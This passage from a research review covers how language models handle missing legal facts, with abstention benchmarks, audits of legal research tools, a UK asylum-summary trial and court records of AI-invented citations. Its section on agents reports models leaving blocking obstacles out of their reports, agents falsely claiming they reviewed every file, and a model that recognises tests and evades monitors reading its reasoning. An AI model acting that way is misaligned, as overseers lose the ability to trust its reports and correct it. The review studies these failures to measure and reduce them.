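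GPT-5 answered each version 25 times and gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave the correct answer 52% of the time. They were correct less often under the standard than under the rule, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sympathy for a party had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-5 is more formalistic than the judges, meaning it follows legal doctrine whatever the consequences.

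The experiment hardly tests how a model weighs different connections to a state, because Klerman and Spamann designed the South Dakota versions so that the correct answer was always the state where both parties lived. A model that considered only the parties' home state would get a perfect score. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota law always requires that answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been a legitimate use of discretion. The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages, since they applied it in 31% of cases when the law as the experiment defined it called for 46%. GPT-4o, an older model, similarly avoided the limit.

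GPT-5's perfect score also doesn't rule out an effect from the order of arguments. Reversing the order changed the decision of GPT-5.1, a closely related model, in 14% to 17% of the split appeals. Those appeals had no agreed answer, whereas the crash case was designed to have one. Order may matter mainly when the law allows more than one answer, as it does for someone asking about excusable neglect.

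A strictly formalistic model would at least resist the influence of a user's last message, but it could make other errors. If it always treated control over the delay as decisive, it would have refused the late claims in *Pioneer*, as the bankruptcy judge did, regardless of the order of the facts.

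## Controlled tests of whether models admit what they do not know

Suppose a model reviews a court file and reports that nobody filed a motion that restarts the time to appeal, when somebody did. The reader could get this same false statement for three different reasons. The motion may be missing from the file, with nothing to show the gap, so the model doesn't know about it. The document may have failed to open, and the model didn't mention the error message it received. Or the model may have stopped before it reached the motion.

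Researchers can remove the answer to test whether a model notices that it lacks one. They need a record of what the model received, such as the error message, to show that it did not report something it had come across, and a record of which documents it opened to show that it never checked.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer as they stand, such as "When did the war end?", from clear questions that a particular model would get wrong. "How long do I have to appeal?" is the first kind until the user says who the opponent is. After that, the question is clear, but the model may still get the rule wrong.

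### A citation with the right holding removed

When American judges cite a case, they often add a short note in parentheses stating what the court in that case decided, known as the holding. CaseHOLD, a test built from US court opinions, hides this note, and the model must pick the right holding from five options. The other four are real, similarly worded holdings from other citations.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) randomly selected 1,670 of the test's 5,314 questions and replaced the right holding in each with a similar one from another case. Demir also added a sixth option to every question, stating that none of the listed holdings was right, which was correct only for the altered questions. The replacements were not unusually tempting. On a scale where 1 means the same wording, their average similarity to the missing holding was 0.28, against 0.30 for CaseHOLD's own wrong options.

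In one passage, a court declines to introduce a remedy that seems fairer to the appellant in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The replacement holding, which comes from a different case, was about claims raised and remedies sought too late. It loosely fits the passage, and all six generative models chose it.

The study also included four decision models, which are built from language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. TypeSafe released the first of them, Jev, in September 2026.

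Demir reports two error rates for the altered test:

- **Wrong-pick rate:** the share of questions without a correct holding in which the model picks one anyway.
- **False-abstention rate:** the share of questions with a correct holding in which the model says there is none.

The last column of the table gives the share of all 5,314 questions on which the model chose a wrong holding. Unlike the two rates above, it includes questions where the right holding was listed but the model chose another. It is calculated from the published accuracy and error rates.

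| Model | Accuracy, original test | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Wrong holding, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
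| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where none of the options was right. A model could do well on the original test and still make this error. Claude Haiku 5.5 found the right holding three times out of four when it was on the list, but chose a wrong one four times out of five when it wasn't. A model can find the best of five options just by comparing them, but to answer "none" it has to decide that even the best one isn't good enough.

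Jev had the lowest wrong-pick rate of the ten, but over the whole test it chose a wrong holding about as often as Gemini did. It made roughly 130 fewer wrong picks than Gemini where the right holding was missing, but about 100 more where it was present. It also abstained needlessly some 950 times, against about 150 for Gemini. At these error rates, Gemini would choose fewer wrong holdings than Jev only if the right one were missing in less than about a quarter of questions. Nobody knows how often the right holding is missing in ordinary legal research.

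A model can also get a low wrong-pick rate by answering "none" too often. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir tested separately, picked a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the altered questions, a lower rate than any model in the table, but it also answered "none" in 58.1% of the questions that did have a right holding.

These differences don't show up in the accuracy scores. On the altered test, pplx-decider scored 73.1% and d1-ultra 73.6%, although pplx-decider chose a wrong holding in 26% of questions and d1-ultra in 20%. The scores are close because d1-ultra abstained more often, and abstentions also count as errors. Demir argues that accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for legal citations, since a needless abstention means one more search for a lawyer, while a wrong citation can end up in a court filing.

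### What a confidence figure is worth

Two further measures concern the probabilities behind the answers. A hypothetical model is given ten questions and answers "none" whenever it gives that option a probability above 50%. Four of the questions have no correct holding, and on these it gives "none" probabilities of 90%, 70%, 40% and 20%. The other six have a correct holding, and on these it gives "none" 60% on one question, 30% on another and 10% on the remaining four. The model picks a holding on two of the four questions that have no correct one, a wrong-pick rate of 50%, and abstains on one of the six that do, a false-abstention rate of 17%.

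AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen question without a correct holding gets a higher probability of "none" than a randomly chosen question with one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of such questions, and 21 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random probabilities would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

A high AUROC means the user can benefit from moving the threshold. If the model in the example said "none" at anything above 35%, its wrong-pick rate would drop to 25% without any new false abstentions. In Demir's study, the decision models had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89. The highest belonged to pplx-decider, which chose "none" on 43.5% of the questions with no right holding. Applying a lower threshold to its probabilities raised this to 57.7%, while its false-abstention rate rose only from 1.8% to 4.2%.

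Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and three are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points. If it gives five more at 60% confidence and three are right, there is no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. ECE does not measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 60% of the time and always reported 60% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but users could not filter out its wrong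 answers by setting a confidence threshold.

In a pilot with 1,000 of the questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence with each answer. When the right holding was missing, it still picked a holding 60% of the time. Its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91 out of 1, so a litigant who asked how sure it was would usually have been given a high figure. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

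The stated confidence figures were somewhat informative. When Demir treated every answer below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the level reached by using a decision model to reject answers. But finding that threshold takes a set of questions with known answers, so a person with one question can't tell that 0.85 from this model is a warning.

### What the CaseHOLD result does not cover

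Most of the generative models were small and cheap, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. All ran on the lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. The results describe the versions available in October 2026, but they don't show how the leading models of that month would perform at higher reasoning settings.

A generative model could return only the letter of an option, so it could not express doubt about its choice, for example by writing that C came closest but might be wrong. Demir also asked the models which holding the citing court gave. That wording suggests that one of the listed holdings is right, even though the sixth option allowed for none of them to be. Demir used one prompt for each type of model and gives no scores for lawyers on the same questions.

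No model could look the case up either, so the test concerns how a model uses the information it has. Some models already had considerable knowledge of the cases. Given only the citation and the five original options, without the passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose the right holding 74% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 50% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Hiding the case names made little difference to accuracy when the models had the full passages, so they did not depend on that knowledge there.

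Authority can be missing because a holding was replaced, but also because a case was overruled, comes from the wrong jurisdiction or does not exist. Demir cites an earlier study with a task closer to legal drafting. Models were told to stop if the facts gave no basis for an argument, but most of them wrote the argument anyway.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models do not all do better. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) used the same method on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, replacing the right answer with a wrong one. Its eight models included several stronger than most of those in the CaseHOLD study. When the right answer was available, they already differed enormously in how often they abstained:

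| Models | Abstention with the right answer available |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra | 0.0% to 0.2% |
| Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised these abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 points, with an average of 5. For six of the eight models, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance after correcting for testing several models at once. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol therefore still chose an option at least 88% of the time when every option was wrong. The Claude models and Astra abstained far more, but they did so almost as often when the right answer was among the options. Astra's abstentions would spare a user some wrong answers but also withhold many right ones, and they are little help in judging whether a right answer exists.

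The CaseHOLD results look better by that standard. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "none" on 62% of the questions without a correct holding and 4% of those with one, a difference of 58 points. Each CaseHOLD question includes a passage that a model can check the options against, which may make a missing answer easier to detect.

*AbstentionBench*, published by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues in 2025, combined twenty sets of questions to test whether models decline to answer when they should. According to Lou and Shin, the paper found that training models to reason at length before they answer reduced their abstention by an average of 24%, even in the subjects that the training covered, and that making models larger helped little.

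A second language model grades whether each answer in *AbstentionBench* counts as an abstention. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the grader's instructions, which include the correct label for whether the tested model should have abstained. That could bias how the grader classifies vague answers, but it is less likely to explain the gap between reasoning models and others, since the same grader judged both. When *AbstentionOPSD* uses these instructions, the grader reads only the final answer, not the reasoning. A model that mentioned a missing fact in its reasoning but answered anyway would count as not abstaining. This is fair to the user, who may never see the reasoning, but the score can't distinguish that model from one that missed the problem.

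The models from 2025 are out of date, but two tests from 2026 had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. All were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions tended to do worse on questions they should not have answered, and they wrote at least as much reasoning on those questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, so the weakness comes at least partly from how developers train for reasoning.

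*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested a larger commercial model, GPT-5.4, on instructions to a robot, each with a picture of the scene. GPT-5.4 abstained less as the researchers raised its reasoning setting from none to high. Because the model was the same throughout, this is more direct evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison between models with different training. But instructions to a robot are very different from a question about an appeal, and neither test covers the leading models of late 2026.

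In the robot test, the six main models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6% when it could have meant more than one object. A question about an appeal deadline that doesn't name the opponent resembles the ambiguous instruction, because both 30 days and 60 days are possible answers and nothing about the question looks wrong.

If the same pattern holds in law, a higher reasoning setting could help some users and harm others. In the tests with an invented insurance policy, GPT-5.4 corrected one of its errors when set to reason before answering, but the researchers had given it every fact. A user who leaves out the decisive fact might get a longer, more convincing argument for the wrong deadline.

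### Facts that the user leaves out

People without lawyers often leave such facts out. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which chief judges and court clerks named missing material information as a recurring problem in these litigants' filings. They also cite an experiment with a mock online court, in which members of the public and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The public were worse at reporting legally relevant details. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the public's claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions. The lay drafters had the facts but didn't convey them well, so a chatbot that relies on users to volunteer the important facts will often not get them.

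Lou and Shin argue that progress could make this worse. Developers train models to reason because it raises scores on tests with complete questions, including legal ones. If that training also makes models less likely to notice a missing fact, lawyers will get better answers while people without lawyers get more confident wrong ones. Retrieval may not help, since research they cite found that leading models grew more confident as they received more text, even when it was not enough to answer the question.

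Lou and Shin's own experiment added typing errors or sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. But the experiment doesn't test their argument, because the changes removed no facts and the scoring counted only right answers, so a response of "I can't tell" got no credit. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point for discussion and call for larger tests with the kind of questions that unrepresented people ask.

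*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test much closer to that. It uses 461 disputes from published court opinions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law. For each dispute, legal experts wrote two versions of the facts, one as the client understands them and one as the court found them. The two versions conflict on about two-thirds of the facts. A language model plays the client and is given only the client's version. The model under test plays the lawyer and has up to ten turns to ask questions before writing a legal memo.

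The experts also listed what a lawyer should ask about or verify in each dispute, about seven points on average. A panel of language models scored the conversation and the memo. These are the results for six of the 26 models:

| Model | Facts covered | Expert questions asked | Legal issues addressed | Claims supported by the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7% | 57.6% | 54.1% | 93.4% |
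| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 39.9% | 42.5% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.0% | 35.5% | 34.8% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.6% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.5% | 38.6% | 25.7% | 74.1% |
| LegalOne-8B | 20.2% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 26.8% |

GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the facts but scored only 36% on the questions it should have asked. The scores can differ because a talkative client supplies many facts without being asked, while the experts' list includes requests for documents, dates and confirmation. In the late-motion example, a client may well mention that the judge gave her until April 17. A lawyer would ask what the extension was for and when the clerk entered the judgment, and the answers would show that the extension was worthless.

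GPT-5.5 had the best overall score for legal analysis, but its memos covered only 54% of the issues on the experts' list. About 93% of its claims had support in the conversation, so a reader who checked a memo against the conversation would find little to object to. The check would also miss the client's own mistakes, because a memo can accurately repeat a mistaken belief. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, the model accepted the client's theory that an agreement was invalid, asked questions that invited her to confirm it, and based the memo on it.

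The models did worse when the simulated client deferred to the lawyer or was reluctant to elaborate, which is when good questions matter most. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that gathered more information produced better legal analysis, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 26 models. This doesn't prove that asking more questions would improve a given model's advice, because a stronger model may be better at both questioning and analysis. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for law, came last, so legal specialization wasn't enough to solve the problem, at least in a model of that size.

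Every conversation in *DLawBench* ends in a memo, so a model cannot decline. The test therefore measures whether a model looks for missing facts, not whether it admits that some are still missing when the questioning ends. A memo that stated what the lawyer could not establish would be safer, and a future version of the test could score this separately. The strongest models of December 2026 came out after those tested and may ask better questions.

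### Obstacles and shortcuts that agents leave out of their reports

An agent that does the work itself leaves a record of what it encountered. If the log shows an error for a missing file and the agent's report doesn't mention it, ignorance can't explain the omission.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the safety testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, has a section called "Blocker Deception" about whether models mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models failed to mention such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. They took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. A newer model can therefore behave better during a task but report on it less fully. Instructions that OpenAI added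 to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions.

"Deception" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. The log is proof that the model received the information, but not of why the report lacks it. A model that compresses an hour of work into three paragraphs may drop an error message as it drops other details, although the effect on someone relying on the report is the same as if the omission were deceptive. To distinguish deception from compression, researchers could compare how often a model leaves out obstacles with how often it leaves out equally important good news.

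The test results may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model that recognizes a test may report more carefully than it does in an office. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, highlights the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. The system card also found that Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so reading the reasoning is not a dependable way to find what the model's report left out.

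Training could make such silence more common. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as reading only the summary of a long document. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many and not mentioning them. Mentions fall either way, so the developer would have to count the shortcuts in the log of the model's actions to tell which happened.

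Work that an agent never did needs another kind of record. In the file reviews described earlier, where agents claimed complete coverage in more than half of the cases in which they had skipped files, the researchers could count the files each agent had touched. The count shows that a claim was false, but not whether the agent had kept track of what it skipped. After a long review, the early steps may have dropped out of its context window. An agent that has lost track can't give an accurate list of unread files from memory, even if it is willing to admit gaps. The software that runs the agent can produce that list because it records every file the agent opens.

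## Evidence from deployed tools and court records

Offices that use a language model for real work usually don't know the right answer in advance, as researchers do in a controlled test, so the model's mistakes are found only when someone checks for them or is harmed by them. The evidence comes mainly from product audits, public agencies that tried a tool, and judges who described an error in a ruling. All of these sources are more likely to reveal false statements than omissions.

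### Legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues report the first preregistered audit of commercial legal research tools. They registered their 202 questions in March 2024, before testing, so they couldn't choose questions based on which ones produced errors. By the end of May they had tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three tools use retrieval. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

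Eighty questions covered general points of law, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a mistaken view of the law. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An incomplete answer was a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct statement without sources. A second grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 48.

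| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because it searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. Nearly half of its other answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

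Magesh and colleagues counted a partly correct answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question, so "incomplete" here doesn't mean that an answer left out a condition. In the first section's hypothetical example, a woman lost her appeal because of an answer in which every sentence was true. That answer would have counted as accurate if it had cited the rules. The audit therefore gives no omission rate, and an unknown number of the answers it counted as accurate may leave out conditions.

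Some omissions counted as hallucinations because they made a statement false. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land but omitted that the state's Supreme Court had struck it down, even though it cited that very case. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts could in theory admit a dying person's last words in any case that met certain conditions, but the federal rule allows them only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

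Two of the mistakes concerned bankruptcy deadlines. Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure covers complaints about whether a debt survives bankruptcy. According to the Westlaw tool, a paragraph in that rule makes the deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that no court could overlook a late filing. No such paragraph exists, and in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) the Supreme Court held that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional. The error seems to have come from a 1996 decision that the search retrieved. A creditor who filed late and trusted this answer might drop a complaint that could still succeed if the debtor failed to object in time. When asked about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, Lexis+ AI described a case about the time limit for going to tax court.

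The tools also got some time limits right. When one question assumed that a six-year limit applied to certain whistleblower retaliation claims, Lexis+ AI explained that Congress had since changed the statute and cited the current section.

Westlaw's tool often repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad citations out of answers also removed lawyers' best clue that the statement was wrong.

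Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where 61% involved faulty reasoning about the retrieved text. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions, so the rates don't show how often these tools misled lawyers in everyday work. The products may also have changed in the more than two years since then. But the problem hasn't disappeared. Demir cites an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote several court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

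### Public defenders test a chatbot on their own questions

Tests in which lawyers ask their own questions and judge the answers are closer to ordinary use. For *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with the New Jersey office that represents criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Experienced defenders asked 100 questions of NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user supplies. Even though it had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, 66% of its answers had problems.

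The main problems were invented citations or wrong references to the briefs, failure to deal with nuanced legal contexts, and output that was incomplete, wordy or unrelated. Incomplete answers are counted together with wordy ones, and a missed nuance may also be a missed exception, so the 66% doesn't measure how often an answer left out something decisive. It also isn't comparable with the hallucination rates above, because a wordy answer can be entirely true.

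The office decided not to use the tool for legal answers. It was concerned about the errors, about sending confidential case details to a commercial model, and about how hard it was for lawyers to trace an answer to its source. Stammbach and colleagues instead built a search engine for the office's past appeal briefs. It covers 2,896 briefs from 25 years, as well as internal documents and public directives. A language model writes short summaries of the briefs that the search engine finds, but no new legal arguments. Defenders tried the search engine with 194 queries. They rated passages from the results and judged 66% of those passages relevant.

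Search tools can also miss relevant passages. Stammbach and colleagues made a public test from 170 of the defenders' queries, each with about three relevant passages. The best of eight ready-made search models placed only 37% of the relevant passages among its first five results. But five passages from old briefs don't look like a full statement of the law, so a defender has an obvious reason to keep looking.

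### Summaries of asylum interviews

A summary leaves out details, and in an asylum claim a missing detail may be the reason the applicant is in danger. The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides these claims, uses a language model to summarize interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes tests run between May and December 2024 of this tool and a second one that searches for information on applicants' home countries.

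Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without them in each phase. Those with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review each transcript. Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed 9% for being inaccurate or lacking information. The evaluation does not report separate figures for the two faults.

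Reviewers later checked a sample of the asylum decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, which weakens this evidence. The trial couldn't show what a caseworker would do with a summary that omitted, say, a threat the applicant had described.

The survey was small, with only 26 caseworkers responding. Only 42% felt that the summaries gave them the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in them. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the trial simple, so a caseworker who doubted a statement had to search for its source.

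Users of the country-information tool reported that 82% of queries produced enough information and references. They could judge what they received, but a caseworker who didn't know a relevant policy note existed could easily have thought an answer was sufficient when it left the note out.

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards. Caseworkers across the asylum system received the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it based the report on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom-of-information requests. It reported that checks on live summaries found a higher error rate than the pilot had, and that Home Office experts had checked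 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed those checks. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so it may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot. Even so, if experts check a random 0.3% of summaries, they will find about three in every 1,000 faulty ones.

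The Home Office's main safeguard is the caseworker. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026), states that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a claim and can't use the tool to decide it. A caseworker who reads all the evidence could catch an omission in the summary. But Illingworth describes the summary as what the decision maker actually reads. The evaluation doesn't show whether caseworkers saved the 23 minutes by finding information in a familiar transcript faster or by reading less of it.

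Asylum applicants are best placed to notice a fact missing from the summary of their interview. They may correct the interview record, but according to Illingworth they don't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that it used AI. The inspector of borders and immigration, who is choosing subjects for next year's inspections, has asked the Open Rights Group for more information, according to a WIRED report described in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

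### What the court database counts

Court rulings are the largest public record of AI mistakes in law. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting them in spring 2025. His database has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure is from NPR (2025), the second from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the third from Demir, and the last from Robert's (2026) ABA Journal profile, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied in a decision that someone relied on material invented by AI, with exceptions for some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

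The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings from recent months.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Demir cites research that fits poorly with this explanation. It found that the rate of invented citations didn't consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may have improved, and lawyers may also be checking more carefully, but the quarterly counts can't separate these causes.

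The database also reflects which rulings are easy to find. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is more accessible there. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases in the database at the start of June. Yet state courts receive many times more civil cases than federal courts. The gap is much more likely to exist because many state rulings never reach a searchable database than because people misuse AI twice as often in federal court.

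Totals also differ between collections. That same week, the legal publisher Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for suspect citations and Westlaw had flagged 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a British barrister's tracker of suspected and confirmed cases had reached 100 in October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. In one of these, which involved no false citation, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement and had asked for something that would make the judge weep.

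Trackers can also include cases in which AI use wasn't established. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write the section that cited them, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case as a generative AI incident.

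The database records only errors that reached a judge and were caught. About 60% of the US cases in June involved people without lawyers, and 40% involved lawyers. In an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a Stanford Law School center, 90% of the law firms in 114 US cases were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may make more mistakes with AI, or large firms may catch more of theirs before filing because they have more staff.

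### Why omissions rarely reach the database

An error enters Charlotin's database only if it appears in a court filing, someone notices it, the judge links it to AI in a ruling, and Charlotin finds that ruling. Invented citations often meet these conditions because the opposing lawyer can look them up and judges know that chatbots invent cases.

An omission can drop out at every step. Someone who wrongly believes that a deadline has passed may file nothing. If a brief leaves out an exception, the other side points to the exception and wins, and nobody needs to ask why the brief didn't mention it. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much this could distort the record:

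| Stage | Invented citations | Omitted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in AI answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Affect a court filing | 500 | 300 |
| Opponent or judge notices | 300 | 150 |
| Judge connects the error with AI | 240 | 2 |
| Ruling enters the database | 168 | 1 |

In this example the two errors are equally common, but the database has 1 omission and 168 instances of the other error. Nobody knows the real percentages, so no one can calculate an omission rate from the database. The small number of recorded omissions is not evidence that omissions are rare.

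Individual losses are hard to document for the same reason. To show that someone lost an appeal because a chatbot left out a deadline, a researcher would need the conversation, the filing date and evidence that the person relied on the answer, but a court normally has only the filing date.

The database's closest category to omissions covers 933 matters, 42% of the October total, in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. The count doesn't distinguish between inventing a holding and repeating a general rule without the limit the court placed on it. A single matter can also fall into several categories. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers' filings included decisions that ChatGPT had made up as well as misrepresented case law.

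A corrected brief can still misdescribe real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a November 2026 ruling from Delaware. After learning that his brief contained nonexistent quotations, a lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa reports that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

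An entry in the database doesn't always mean that someone lost because of AI. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win despite false citations because they were right on the law (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). He also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That is reasonable for invented citations, since 2,334 is tiny beside the millions of cases that courts handle, but it doesn't extend to mistakes that his method can't detect.

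### The duty to check

Courts mostly put the responsibility on whoever files the document. In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska court didn't need to decide whether AI was involved, because lawyers have to verify their citations either way. It removed the fictitious cases and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

Some courts and regulators are adding this duty to their rules or considering it. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to include a verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Demir describes a proposal in Texas under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers.

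Penalties vary widely. One judge quoted by AFP fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of his motion. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers and spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

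Courts give people without lawyers only limited leniency. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes fines of $10,000 in Missouri and $2,900 in Michigan for invented citations. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, chose not to punish a man it suspected of the same thing, but reminded litigants that "Accuracy and honesty matter." Some courts also try to help people before they file. The Alaska Court System, which developed a chatbot with the company LawDroid, now trains clerks and librarians to direct people who use AI to reliable court materials.

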